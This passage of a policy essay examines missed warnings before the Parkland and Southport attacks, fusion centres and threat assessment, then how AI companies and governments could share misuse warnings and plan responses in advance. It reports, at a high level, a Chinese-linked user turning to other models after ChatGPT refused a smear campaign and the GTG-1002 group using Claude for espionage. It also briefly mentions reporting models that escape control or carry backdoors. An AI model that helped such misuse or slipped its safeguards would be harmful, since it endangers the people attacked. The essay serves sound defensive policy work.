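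The FBI had closed the first case because it could not identify "Nikolas Cruz", and the January caller had now identified him. The operator could see both the closed case and the new information on her screen. MPR News' *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018) reports that she and her supervisor gave differing accounts of their conversation, so it is unclear what they made of the two together. According to the House committee, the operator asked none of the standard probing questions. The line took about 1.5 million calls and e-mails in 2017 with a staff of a little over 160, so overload of the kind described earlier may have contributed. But the danger in this call was not hard to recognize. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, acknowledged in the Miami Herald that staff should have assessed it as a potential threat to life and forwarded it.

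Chris Swecker, a former FBI agent quoted there, wanted field offices to evaluate tips themselves again. A central tip line makes it easier to connect a tip from Mississippi with one from Florida, and it did so in this case. But agents in Miami could have searched the same records and then driven to Cruz's home. The FBI's immediate remedy was to double the number of agents who supervise the review of tips taken by other staff.

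The Broward County sheriff's office had also received a tip that Cruz might be a "school shooter in the making", but its deputies reportedly did not report it.

The tip easily justified a visit, but it is much less certain that a visit would have stopped Cruz. Bowdich told senators that he was not sure the FBI could have prevented the attack "even had we done everything right", as The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting* reports. The bureau has an obvious interest in that view, but it has some merit. Cruz was 19 and could legally own a rifle, and Florida had no law allowing courts to take guns from dangerous people until March 2018, three weeks after the shooting. Agents might have found grounds to arrest him, or persuaded the family he was living with to lock the guns away, or had an inconclusive conversation and left.

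### Southport, 2019–24

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He killed three girls and wounded eight other children and two adults. In April 2026 a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford published its findings on the events before the attack. The table draws on the inquiry's chronology (Southport Inquiry, 2026). Prevent is the British programme meant to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism.

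| Date | Signal | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | He tells police he has taken a knife to school about ten times and would have used it | Lancashire police, his school | The school expels him; police alert the county council but do not effectively pass on what he intended |
| 5 December 2019 | His new school reports the knives and his searches about school shootings | Prevent | Closes the case on 31 January 2020 |
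| 11 December 2019 | He returns to his old school to attack a boy, and hits another pupil with a hockey stick | Merseyside Police, the council, Prevent | A court gives him a ten-month supervision order |
| 1 February 2021 | The new school reports posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's regime | Prevent | Closes the case in two weeks |
| 22 April 2021 | The school reports that he has been reading about a London terrorist attack | Prevent | Closes the case in about two weeks |
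| 17 March 2022 | Police find him on a bus with a knife; he says he wanted to stab someone and mentions poison | Lancashire police | Take him home without arresting him |
| June 2023 to July 2024 | He buys three machetes and two kitchen knives online | Retailers, delivery firms; his father knows of some | Nobody tells the police |
| 22 July 2024 | He tries to take a taxi to his first school, apparently with a knife | His parents | They stop him and tell no agency |

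Local boundaries complicated his case. He lived in Lancashire, but his doctor and first school were in Sefton, which a different police force covers. Lancashire's mental-health service for children turned down a referral from his new school because his doctor was in Sefton. In December 2019 the school wrote to a police officer, saying it feared he would "fall through the cracks".

Officers closed all three Prevent referrals because they saw no terrorist or extremist concern. None reached a Channel panel, a local meeting of agencies that arranges support for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) found that the second and third assessments used only information from the referral form, although the officers noted the earlier referrals. The review concluded that the case should have gone to Channel.

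Prevent had a category that could have brought him within its remit, but the officers didn't use it. A letter to Prevent staff in June 2019, six months before the first referral, described a category of "mixed, unclear and unstable" ideology. It included people obsessed with massacres who had no particular target group, and gave high-school shootings as an example.

The inquiry puts most weight on the bus incident. Lancashire police had sent two probationary constables, who knew very little of his history and put his behaviour down to mental illness. Fulford concluded that officers with even a basic grasp of that history would have arrested him and, in all probability, searched his home. They would have found materials for a poison there and a terrorist manual on his computer. The force accepts that it had an opportunity to arrest him, according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’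 by police and agencies to assess risk* (2026).

Fulford found that the attack would not have happened if the parents had reported what they knew in the final week before it. He also thought it highly likely that proper arrangements and reasonable resources from December 2019 onwards would have prevented the attack.

In their submission to the inquiry, the regional counter-terrorism police (CTPNW, 2025) argued that witnesses had relied selectively on the earlier reviews' conclusions. The Home Office review was a desk exercise, done without interviewing the officers or giving them a right of reply. It found that they had mostly complied with the policies of the time but faulted their judgement.

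A Channel place might not have changed much either. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) also examined the case of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014. Channel took him on and offered him a mentor to discuss his ideology, but in 2021 he murdered the MP Sir David Amess. Channel is voluntary, and the Southport attacker refused most of what other services offered him. He attended 0.7 per cent of his classes at his last school and none of his family therapy sessions over nearly two years. An arrest in March 2022 would not have depended on his cooperation, so it is the more convincing missed opportunity.

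### Fragments, categories and closed files

Each agency can make a defensible decision from its own part of the information and still be wrong about the person. Suppose 1 in 100,000 teenagers is planning a deadly attack, and four agencies each hold one signal about the same boy. Each signal is 20 times as likely to appear if a teenager is planning an attack as if he is not.

| Signals pooled | Chance that he is planning an attack |
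|---|---|
| One | 0.02% |
| Two | 0.4% |
| Three | 7% |
| Four | 62% |

At the earlier threshold of 0.5 per cent for a police visit, no agency alone would come close to acting. Any two together would fall just short of the threshold, and three would be well past it.

The figures assume that the signals are independent, but those in agency files often aren't. In October 2019 the boy's expulsion, the police log and two referrals to mental-health services all came from the same disclosures about a knife. Counting them as four independent signals would have badly overstated the danger. Pooling files helps only if a person reads them closely enough to notice when records share a source.

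Agencies also use their own categories. Prevent looked for terrorism, while children's services looked for harm to a child, and the inquiry found that they concentrated more on the risk to the boy than on the risk from him. On 17 December 2019, six days after the hockey-stick attack, social workers met Prevent, both police forces, both schools and the mental-health service, so nearly everyone with relevant information was present. They concluded that there was no evidence that he or his brother was at risk of significant harm. That conclusion was reasonable, but the meeting should have focused on the risk he posed to others.

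Agencies also lost information as they passed it on. In March 2020 the youth justice service rated his risk of causing serious harm as medium, apparently unaware that he had said he meant to use the knives. It lowered the rating to low that December. In February 2024 a mental-health worker completing a form entered "none" for the risks he posed to others. The recorded risk fell even though he had only stayed at home and avoided the people assessing him.

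A closed file can make this worse, because readers can easily mistake it for a finding that someone is harmless. The Mississippi agents had closed their case because they had no name. The first Prevent case ended with a note that he was "extremely vulnerable" and that other agencies were in place to support him. Within six weeks, the forensic mental-health service had closed its case too. A written reason, as described earlier, would protect the next reader from this mistake.

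Legal caution took different forms. In Japan, police hesitated to confront a religious body. The FBI agents never asked prosecutors because they expected a refusal. In May 2022 the boy's last school asked Lancashire's safeguarding hub for his history with social services. The hub replied that it could share this only with a parent's consent or if there was an immediate safeguarding risk. His father had already told another council team not to share its assessment with the youth justice service.

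Rules like these exist for good reasons. Parents who expect everything they tell a family support worker to reach the police may stop asking for help, and most children with difficult behaviour never hurt anyone. But the hub needed the whole history to judge whether there was an immediate risk, and nobody had put it together. One solution is to let a small, named group read the full file and tell the school only whether it needs to take precautions. This would give the school more information about the danger while disclosing less about the family.

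Sharing can also fail at the receiving end. When he changed schools in March 2022, the old school sent his full safeguarding record to the new one, but staff there did not open it until after the attack.

The underlying problem, and the most important conclusion of Fulford's report by his own account, was that nobody took responsibility for the risk. Lancashire police thought their part was complete once they had made a referral to the council's hub, and they did not routinely hear what happened next. According to Lancashire Constabulary (2025), the force dealt with seven incidents involving him between October 2019 and March 2023. His school understood the danger best but had the least power to act on it. It had been left "holding the baby!", as someone remarked at a meeting in January 2020.

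### What fusion centres achieved

Governments usually respond to such failures by putting the agencies' information in one place. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American states and cities set up fusion centres, where federal, state and local officials pool information about terrorism and other crime.

In October 2012, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, the result of a two-year inquiry. Its staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports from 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had never published 188 of them, some because they were useless and others because they might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy. Of the 386 unclassified reports it did publish, only 94 had any connection with terrorism. The investigators found no report that had uncovered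 a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The department could not say how much federal money had been spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The department called the findings out of date and misleading. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, also rejected the main conclusion. The strongest point in their favour is that the investigators counted formal reports sent to Washington, while much of a fusion centre's value may come from phone calls between local forces. In 2013 the staff of the House Committee on Homeland Security visited 32 centres and found that the network was improving but still had trouble measuring its results. Trouble measuring results is a weak defence after a decade of funding, but it doesn't show that the centres were useless.

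A later case is more favourable to fusion centres. The *Washington Post* reported in *Red Flags* (2021) that before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, analysts at Washington's fusion centre saw signs of planned violence and alerted their counterparts around the country. The Capitol was still badly defended, even though the centre had done its job.

A good fusion centre might have helped in Japan, where separate police forces were handling the murders, the compound and the missing family. It would have added little at Parkland, because the FBI already had both tips in one database and a staff member had found both. In Southport the agencies met repeatedly. A centre that could pool information but not assign the case to anyone would have improved the file but probably not changed the outcome.

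### What the Virginia trial measured

A threat-assessment team brings together people from different professions to decide what to do about a particular person. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues developed a version for schools. The team usually includes a head teacher, a psychologist or counsellor and a school police officer. They interview the student who made the threat and any witnesses, then decide whether the threat was a passing outburst or showed serious intent. An explanation and an apology can settle an outburst. For a serious threat, the team takes steps to protect the intended victims, and in the gravest cases it also arranges a mental-health assessment and a police investigation.

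Cornell, Korrie Allen and Xitao Fan tested this in *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* (2012). They randomly assigned 40 schools to use the guidelines or continue their normal discipline, and followed 201 students who had made threats. The table compares the odds of each outcome, adjusted for the students' sex, race and school level and the severity of the threat.

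| Outcome for a student who made a threat | Odds in schools using the guidelines, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Received counselling | 3.98 |
| School met the parents | 2.57 |
| Long suspension | 0.35 |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 0.13 |

This is good evidence that the teams made schools less punitive and more likely to offer help. Most students who make threats will never carry them out, so this reduces the harm from false alarms. The teams may also prevent some hand-offs between schools, though the trial did not examine this. When the Southport attacker was expelled, his new teachers had to learn his history from scratch. But he had said he intended to use a knife, so he might well have been removed under Cornell's guidelines too.

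The trial did not measure whether the teams prevent attacks, and it was far too small to do so. If 1 in 1,000 students who make a threat went on to commit a serious attack, we would expect 0.2 attacks among 201 students. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate, researchers would need roughly 47,000 students who had made threats in each group, and no school system is likely to run a trial that large.

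The trial also did not test cooperation between separate agencies, because the teams were inside schools and each included an officer who already worked there. Cornell was also evaluating his own method. Having a team does not ensure that it assesses threats well. The Florida commission that investigated the Parkland shooting reported in 2019 that Cruz's school had begun a threat assessment of him in 2016 and handled it poorly.

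### Giving one agency the case

Fulford recommended that the second phase of his inquiry consider which single agency or structure should monitor children who pose a high risk of serious harm to others and coordinate the response. He also wants a shared risk-assessment tool, so that police officers and psychiatrists start from the same basic history. The government agreed with all 67 of his recommendations in July 2026 and expects the second-phase report in spring 2027, according to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026).

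A lead agency would address the failure that information-sharing does not fix. But it would need a threshold for accepting cases, and the next dangerous teenager could fall just below it. Britain already has a system for agencies to jointly manage dangerous offenders in the community. It could in theory have taken on the Southport attacker after his convictions in 2020, but Fulford thought a child was never likely to be referred without an exceptionally strong assessment of his risk, which nobody had made. The new agency should therefore accept cases that are merely unresolved, such as a third referral after two closures, and assess the risk itself.

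It would also keep a list of children the state considers potentially violent, most of whom would never attack anyone. Something gruesome that a child wrote at 13 shouldn't count against them in a job interview at 19. Each entry needs a date on which someone must justify keeping it or delete it. That decision should rest on fresh evidence, because in the Southport case the boy's risk rating fell mainly because people had stopped seeing him.

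Prevent now requires a senior officer to consider the cumulative risk and give approval before a repeat referral can be closed. This rule would have applied to the Southport attacker in February and April 2021. A supervisor approved those closures too, so the rule's benefit depends on the senior officer reading the earlier files and not just the summary.

Progress has been slower on telling others when a case is closed. Fulford wanted the police to notify the local force and whoever made the referral, and to give them feedback, unless there were strong reasons not to. In July 2026, the counter-terrorism police were still working out whether the law allows them to do this routinely.

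## Sharing warnings between AI companies and with government

The agencies involved in the Southport case knew about one another and could arrange to meet. But an AI company usually doesn't know which other chatbots a user has tried, and it rarely learns what the user did afterwards. A rival company, a bank or a social media platform may have the missing information without knowing that anyone needs it.

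### What a single company can see

A user banned by one company can open an account with a competitor in minutes, and the competitor has only the base rate to judge them by. In the earlier example of 50 planners among 500 million users, suppose a user sets off the detector on one chatbot, then asks another when a particular building is busiest. The first company puts the odds that the user is a planner at 0.00009, and the second puts them at 0.00001. Both are far below the 0.005 that would justify a police visit, but combining the two companies' evidence gives odds of 0.009.

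A user whose request is refused by one AI model can also turn to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. According to OpenAI's account in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own machines. Another of the user's reports named the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not confirm that claim.

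OpenAI learned about the campaign only because it had not yet banned the user, who kept coming back. Its investigators then found the campaign's hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, in posts that did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. The social media companies could see the fake accounts but not the plan. These companies took down almost 200 accounts in the first few days, by the user's count. The posts that OpenAI found had hardly any readers.

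Warning other AI developers would have done little good here, because developers don't monitor models that run on other people's computers. The social media companies were in a much better position to act. The plan in the refused request set out the campaign's themes nearly two weeks before the posts appeared, so a tip to those companies might have helped if anyone at OpenAI had noticed the request in time.

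Developers also see users' requests but not the harm that results. In the same report, OpenAI describes scammers in Cambodia who, judging by their prompts, were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI had no way to check these figures, though the victims' banks could have. Another group posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued public alerts about that scam, so they had evidence from victims, while OpenAI had the scammers' drafts.

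### GTG-1002, from detection to publication

Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors a hacking group it calls GTG-1002. In 2025 the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

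The table combines Anthropic's dates with testimony that Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, gave in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic says only that it detected the campaign in "mid-September". The table uses 15 September, so some of the delays could be off by several days.

| Event | Date in 2025 | Time since the previous event |
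|---|---|---|
| First confirmed attack activity | 1 September or later | |
| Anthropic detects the campaign | 15 September | Up to 14 days |
| Anthropic completes ten days of investigation, bans and notifications | 25 September | 10 days |
| Anthropic publishes its account | 13 November | 49 days |
| Graham testifies to Congress | 17 December | 34 days |

An organisation the group attacked on the first day could have waited up to 24 days to hear from Anthropic. Anthropic did not know about the campaign for up to 14 of those days, so faster detection would probably have helped the most. Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why it had taken so long, and Graham replied that the group was sophisticated and well resourced.

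Some protection began before the ten days ended, because Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. But its report has no dates for individual break-ins or notifications, so outsiders can't tell whether any victim was warned in time to prevent a theft.

The seven weeks before publication mattered most to organisations that Anthropic had not identified as targets. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) objected that even the published report gave them little they could use. Reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Murray pointed out that Anthropic had published none, so defenders could not check whether they were victims too. A security consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

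Other critics doubted how much Claude had done by itself. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had understated the human role. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day, because it had wrongly said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

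Murray's objection matters more to anyone trying to act on the warning. According to Graham, Anthropic shared indicators with partners, including other frontier developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. The indicators would help another AI company find the same group among its users, but a chemical manufacturer outside those agreements had nothing to look for.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the indicators out of a public report. Attackers read such reports and can switch to new servers. Legitimate security testers also use many of the group's tools, so traces of those tools would have caused false alarms. But these reasons support sending security teams a confidential notice within days and publishing the full account later, once investigators have checked it.

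Anthropic might have handled one such campaign through phone calls and personal contacts. But Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 tracked groups, and companies need a routine for sharing warnings about that many.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

Software security already has a routine for sharing warnings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details only after they have had time to fix it. Two proposals from 2024 adapted this routine to dangerous capabilities in AI models, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. They are a Federation of American Scientists memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, and the longer paper behind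 it, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Because these warnings are about a model, they don't have to name a user.

Finders, such as company staff, government testers or independent researchers, discover the capability and report it to a coordinator. The coordinator is a government office that sorts the reports by urgency and passes the important ones to defenders, the companies and agencies that can respond to the danger.

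In the memo's example, a company finds that a model it is developing can break into simulated computer systems unaided. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the finding and then pays the company to use the same model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that the operators can fix them before an attacker has a similar model.

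Under the memo's plan, the coordinator would sit in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The suggested initial budget was $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That is enough for an expert to study each one, which is not true of the funding for the tips and suspicious-activity reports described earlier. Congress would assign each type of danger to a lead agency in advance, and threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council. Choosing the lead agencies beforehand is the best part of the design, since the Southport case showed what can happen when many agencies know about a danger and none is responsible for it.

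Many of the experts interviewed for the longer paper thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. According to the paper, this vagueness could lead some companies to report too much because they fear being sued for leaving something out, and others to report too little because they are unsure whether the law would protect them.

The design also relied on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report test results to the bureau, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Meanwhile, the danger has become less hypothetical. According to the memo, the models of 2024 raised no immediate concern, but two years later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger threshold for cyberattacks.

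*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) extends the design to models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and subject to fewer rules. Finders would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping human control, security breaches such as the theft of a model, and hidden faults such as backdoors. They would use a standard form covering the evidence, where the model is in use and the state of its security. The coordinator would review the form at least once a year and could revise it sooner if a new kind of danger appeared.

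Mehta's coordinator would look for the same problem at several companies, because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere. Each group of defenders would agree in advance on its first steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access. The groups would be independent of the companies whose reports they handle. Technical staff from those companies could take turns serving in the groups, but would have to step aside when they had a conflict of interest.

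Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot, since neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has the power to demand such reports. The companies with the most to hide would probably report the least, but the pilot would still let officials practise sorting and routing real reports before a law made them compulsory. Mehta also suggests testing the system with exercises.

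The Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* suggests a weekly council where senior security officials and technical leaders from American frontier developers would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The council could spot slow trends that no single company would notice. But it would not discuss a report that arrived the day after a meeting until six days later, so urgent cases would need a faster route.

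### When fixes come too slowly

These proposals copy the process for reporting and fixing software flaws, which can itself be too slow. In a hypothetical case, security researchers use AI models to audit a programming language that many websites depend on. They find two critical flaws and report them privately to the maintainers, who need ten days to prepare the fixes.

Word of the flaws leaks after seven days. Attackers using AI might now find the flaws themselves before the fixes are ready, so some large sites temporarily limit access.

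The finders and maintainers in this case have done their jobs, but the leak has given attackers a three-day head start. The large sites can protect themselves only because they can limit access instead of installing a fix. That burdens their readers, though, and the sites can't know whether any attacker was ready.

A leak becomes more likely as more people learn about a security flaw. If each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it before the fix is ready, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with a hundred. A coordinator can reduce this risk by telling most defenders only the fix's release date and the flaw's severity. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announce important updates in advance this way, without revealing what they repair.

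Fixes can also fall behind even if nothing leaks, because a model could report flaws far faster than a few volunteer maintainers could check them. For example, an AI company might use its model to find and report 5,000 flaws in widely used software, and the maintainers might fix only 200 of them, or 4 per cent, in the first few months.

A fix also protects nobody until people install it. Michael Coates, a security investor, cited figures from Verizon in testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on a US government watch list in a median of five days. These figures cover different sets of flaws, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but many defenders are clearly weeks too slow.

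People who find flaws could ease the load on maintainers by ranking their reports and sending a tested fix with each one. At the same hearing, Royal Hansen of Google described CodeMender, a project that uses AI to find and repair flaws. Maintainers would still have to review the repairs, since a bad repair can break the software or add a new flaw.

### The channels that exist now

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement should help when a member discovers a new way to attack or misuse a model. But the forum focuses on large-scale dangers to public safety and national security, so the agreement is probably of little use for tracking one angry customer from chatbot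 to chatbot. The forum's members also did not include the Chinese developers whose models the smear campaign reportedly used.

Government AI institutes mostly act as finders. CAISI tests Anthropic's models before release under a voluntary agreement, and the UK AI Security Institute ran the simulated company network test described earlier. These institutes study what models can do and are not set up to receive tips about individual users.

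Sector sharing centres, which Americans call Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, are the closest thing to a coordinator for live attacks. American banks set up one of the first in 1999, and other industries followed. A company that has been attacked sends the technical details to its centre, which can pass them to other members without naming the victim. Hansen told Congress that AI makes sharing within each sector more important, because hospitals and energy companies face different problems. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a centre dedicated to AI.

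Contacts between developers and the US government still seemed rather loose at the end of 2025. When Representative Josh Brecheen asked Graham which division of the Department of Homeland Security to thank for working with Anthropic, Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. He may have been the wrong person to ask, but he also told the committee that developers and government needed stronger channels for sharing signs of misuse.

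Many other countries have even less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30 per cent, or seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The real number could be somewhat higher, because a review of public information would miss confidential arrangements.

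### Fingerprints of terrorist content

Social media companies have been sharing one type of warning since 2016, when Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a common database of terrorist content. The four companies later founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs the database. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash, the digital fingerprint described earlier. Other members compare uploads with the database, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match. Members don't have to exchange the video or the name of the person who posted it.

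In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Because people kept posting altered versions, it also fingerprinted more than 800 visually distinct videos related to the attack and added the fingerprints to the shared database.

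AI companies could share fingerprints of things that stay the same, such as a piece of malware, a payment card or a server address. But people can phrase a request for help with an attack in many ways, so a fingerprint of one conversation will rarely match another. To warn a competitor about a person, a company would have to share its judgement of that person. The competitor can check whether a video matches a fingerprint, but it can't check a judgement about a conversation it hasn't seen.

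In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) argued that when platforms cooperate through systems like the video database, they can spread one another's mistakes and make it harder for outsiders to see who is responsible. A shared list of people would have the same problems, with worse consequences for anyone listed by mistake.

### Legal obstacles and wrongful blacklisting

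Privacy law makes it easier to warn the police than to warn a competitor. The US Stored Communications Act lets the services it covers give the government a customer's messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It has no such exception for sharing messages with another company, though it is less strict about sharing account details. It is unclear how far the Act applies to chatbots. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for sharing any personal data and faces extra restrictions on data about criminal offences.

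A technique called private set intersection could reduce the loss of privacy. It lets two companies find out which entries appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. A company could use it to learn whether any of its customers are on a competitor's list of banned users. The method works only if the person gave both companies the same email address, phone number or card, so it would miss the most careful attackers.

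Competition law is another worry, because a joint decision by rivals to refuse a customer can look like an illegal boycott. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly exempted such sharing. The Federation of American Scientists proposed similar protection for safety information that an independent coordinator shares between AI companies, through either a new law or a Federal Trade Commission letter promising not to take action. Companies can also lower the risk by exchanging evidence and deciding separately how to act on it.

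Companies fear that a report could reveal trade secrets or be used against them by a regulator. The 2015 Act limits their liability for sharing cyber threat information, and the memo recommended similar protection for reports on AI capabilities, along with an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. Any such protection should cover only the act of sharing. If it also covered the underlying problem, a careless developer could escape a lawsuit by reporting its own negligence.

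The 2015 Act offers only narrow and unreliable protection for sharing these warnings. It covers technical information about cyberattacks, which would include much of the evidence on GTG-1002 but not a conversation about shooting someone. The Act also lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and when Graham testified that December, it was due to expire again on 30 January 2026. Company lawyers are unlikely to approve a permanent system that depends on a protection that might expire within weeks.

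An intelligence agency may know that an account belongs to a foreign hacking group but be unable to explain how it knows, because that information is secret. It can still give the company the account name so the company can look for evidence in its own records. If the company finds none, it shouldn't ban the user just because an agency asked, since some governments would use such requests against their critics.

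Wrongful blacklisting is the strongest objection to sharing names. Suppose five companies each ban 10,000 people a year for planning violence, and 5 per cent of the bans are mistakes. Without sharing, 2,500 innocent people each lose one account. If every company copies the others' bans and these people use all five services, they lose 12,500 accounts in total. A later reviewer may also mistake the copied bans for independent signals.

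British banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, can flag a customer in a shared database only if they have enough evidence to report the case to the police. Flags for fraud generally expire after six years, and customers can challenge them with Cifas and then with an independent ombudsman. These safeguards reduce the harm from mistaken flags, but people have still lost bank accounts because they were wrongly flagged.

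AI companies could adopt the same rules and also agree that a shared entry can prompt a review but never an automatic ban. Each entry should include the date, the reason and the company that made it, so that the recipient can ask for details and avoid counting the same evidence twice. If someone seems about to attack, referring them to the police is more useful than adding them to a list, because other AI companies can do little more than close the person's accounts.

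People can challenge their inclusion on a warning list only if they know about it, but telling a real attacker could prompt him to hide evidence or act sooner. A company could delay the notice during an investigation, up to a fixed limit of perhaps 90 days, and an outside official would have to approve any extension. Some innocent people would then be on the list for three months without knowing it, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

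## Responses prepared in advance

In the warehouse example, approving the referral took six of the 23 days. If the company had agreed beforehand to refer any threat that its reviewers called credible, the officers could have arrived four days before the fire instead of two days after it.

Staff spent those six days arguing about whether the evidence was good enough, whether acting was worth the downsides, and who had the authority to decide. A company can settle most of this before a case arises. People will probably also argue more honestly then, because nobody knows yet which customer will complain or whose product launch will suffer. During an emergency, staff then only have to decide whether the case meets the agreed conditions.

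The drawback of preparing responses in advance is that the people writing the rules can't foresee everything about a later case. One compromise is to make the planned action the default but let a named person stop it by giving a written reason.

### The parts of a plan

A usable plan has a trigger, an action, an owner, a deadline and a condition for standing down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can restrict AI models after releasing them, gives an example of a trigger and an action. The table adds an invented owner, deadline and condition for standing down.

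| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen |
| Action | Keep the model running for safety-critical customers and switch everyone else to the previous one |
| Owner | The security lead on duty, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | One hour after the lead receives the evidence |
| Standing down | Outside testers can't repeat the misuse after a fix; if they have no answer in 14 days, an executive must justify any extension |

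Staff could still argue about what counts as "clear evidence", but many real commitments are vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

O'Brien and colleagues' version of the plan starts with an emergency meeting, which uses up some of the time the trigger saved. One of their fictional scenarios handles authority better. A model begins to misbehave at one in the morning, and by five the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. It turns out that the model itself caused the problem, but the same arrangement would also work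 for misuse by a person.

A company can also give many people the power to stop a system, as Toyota did by letting any worker on its production line halt it by pulling a cord. Sharing this power makes people less likely to miss a danger, but it also increases the chance of a mistaken stop. If 50 employees each have a 1 per cent chance of stopping a model by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is about 39 per cent. That risk is tolerable if somebody can restart the model within minutes, but much less so if hospitals that use it have to switch to paper.

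Planners can easily forget to specify when a response should end. Without that condition, a temporary restriction can last for years because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting it, or the sales department can get it lifted in a week.

### Cash before the flood

Disaster relief offers some unusually direct evidence on pre-agreed triggers. In July 2020 the World Food Programme, a United Nations agency, sent money to poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh before a severe flood reached its peak. The agencies had already agreed who would receive the money and which forecast would trigger its release, and a UN emergency fund had set the money aside. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied the results.

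The plan had two triggers, both tied to forecasts for a single gauging station. The first was met on 4 July, when forecasters put the chance of a one-in-five-year flood above 50 per cent, with ten days' notice. WFP then began telephoning households to check their details. The second was met on 11 July, when the five-day forecast put the river 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which committed WFP to paying. Having two triggers let WFP start the slow, cheap work on weaker evidence than it needed to spend the money.

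Payments began three days later. WFP sent each of 23,434 households enough money for about two weeks of food ($53, according to Anticipation Hub). The money arrived an average of seven days before the flood peaked locally. For the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, so households without a working account there got nothing. This let the researchers compare 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 from the same lists that it had left out.

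| Outcome | Without the cash | With the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | 28% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
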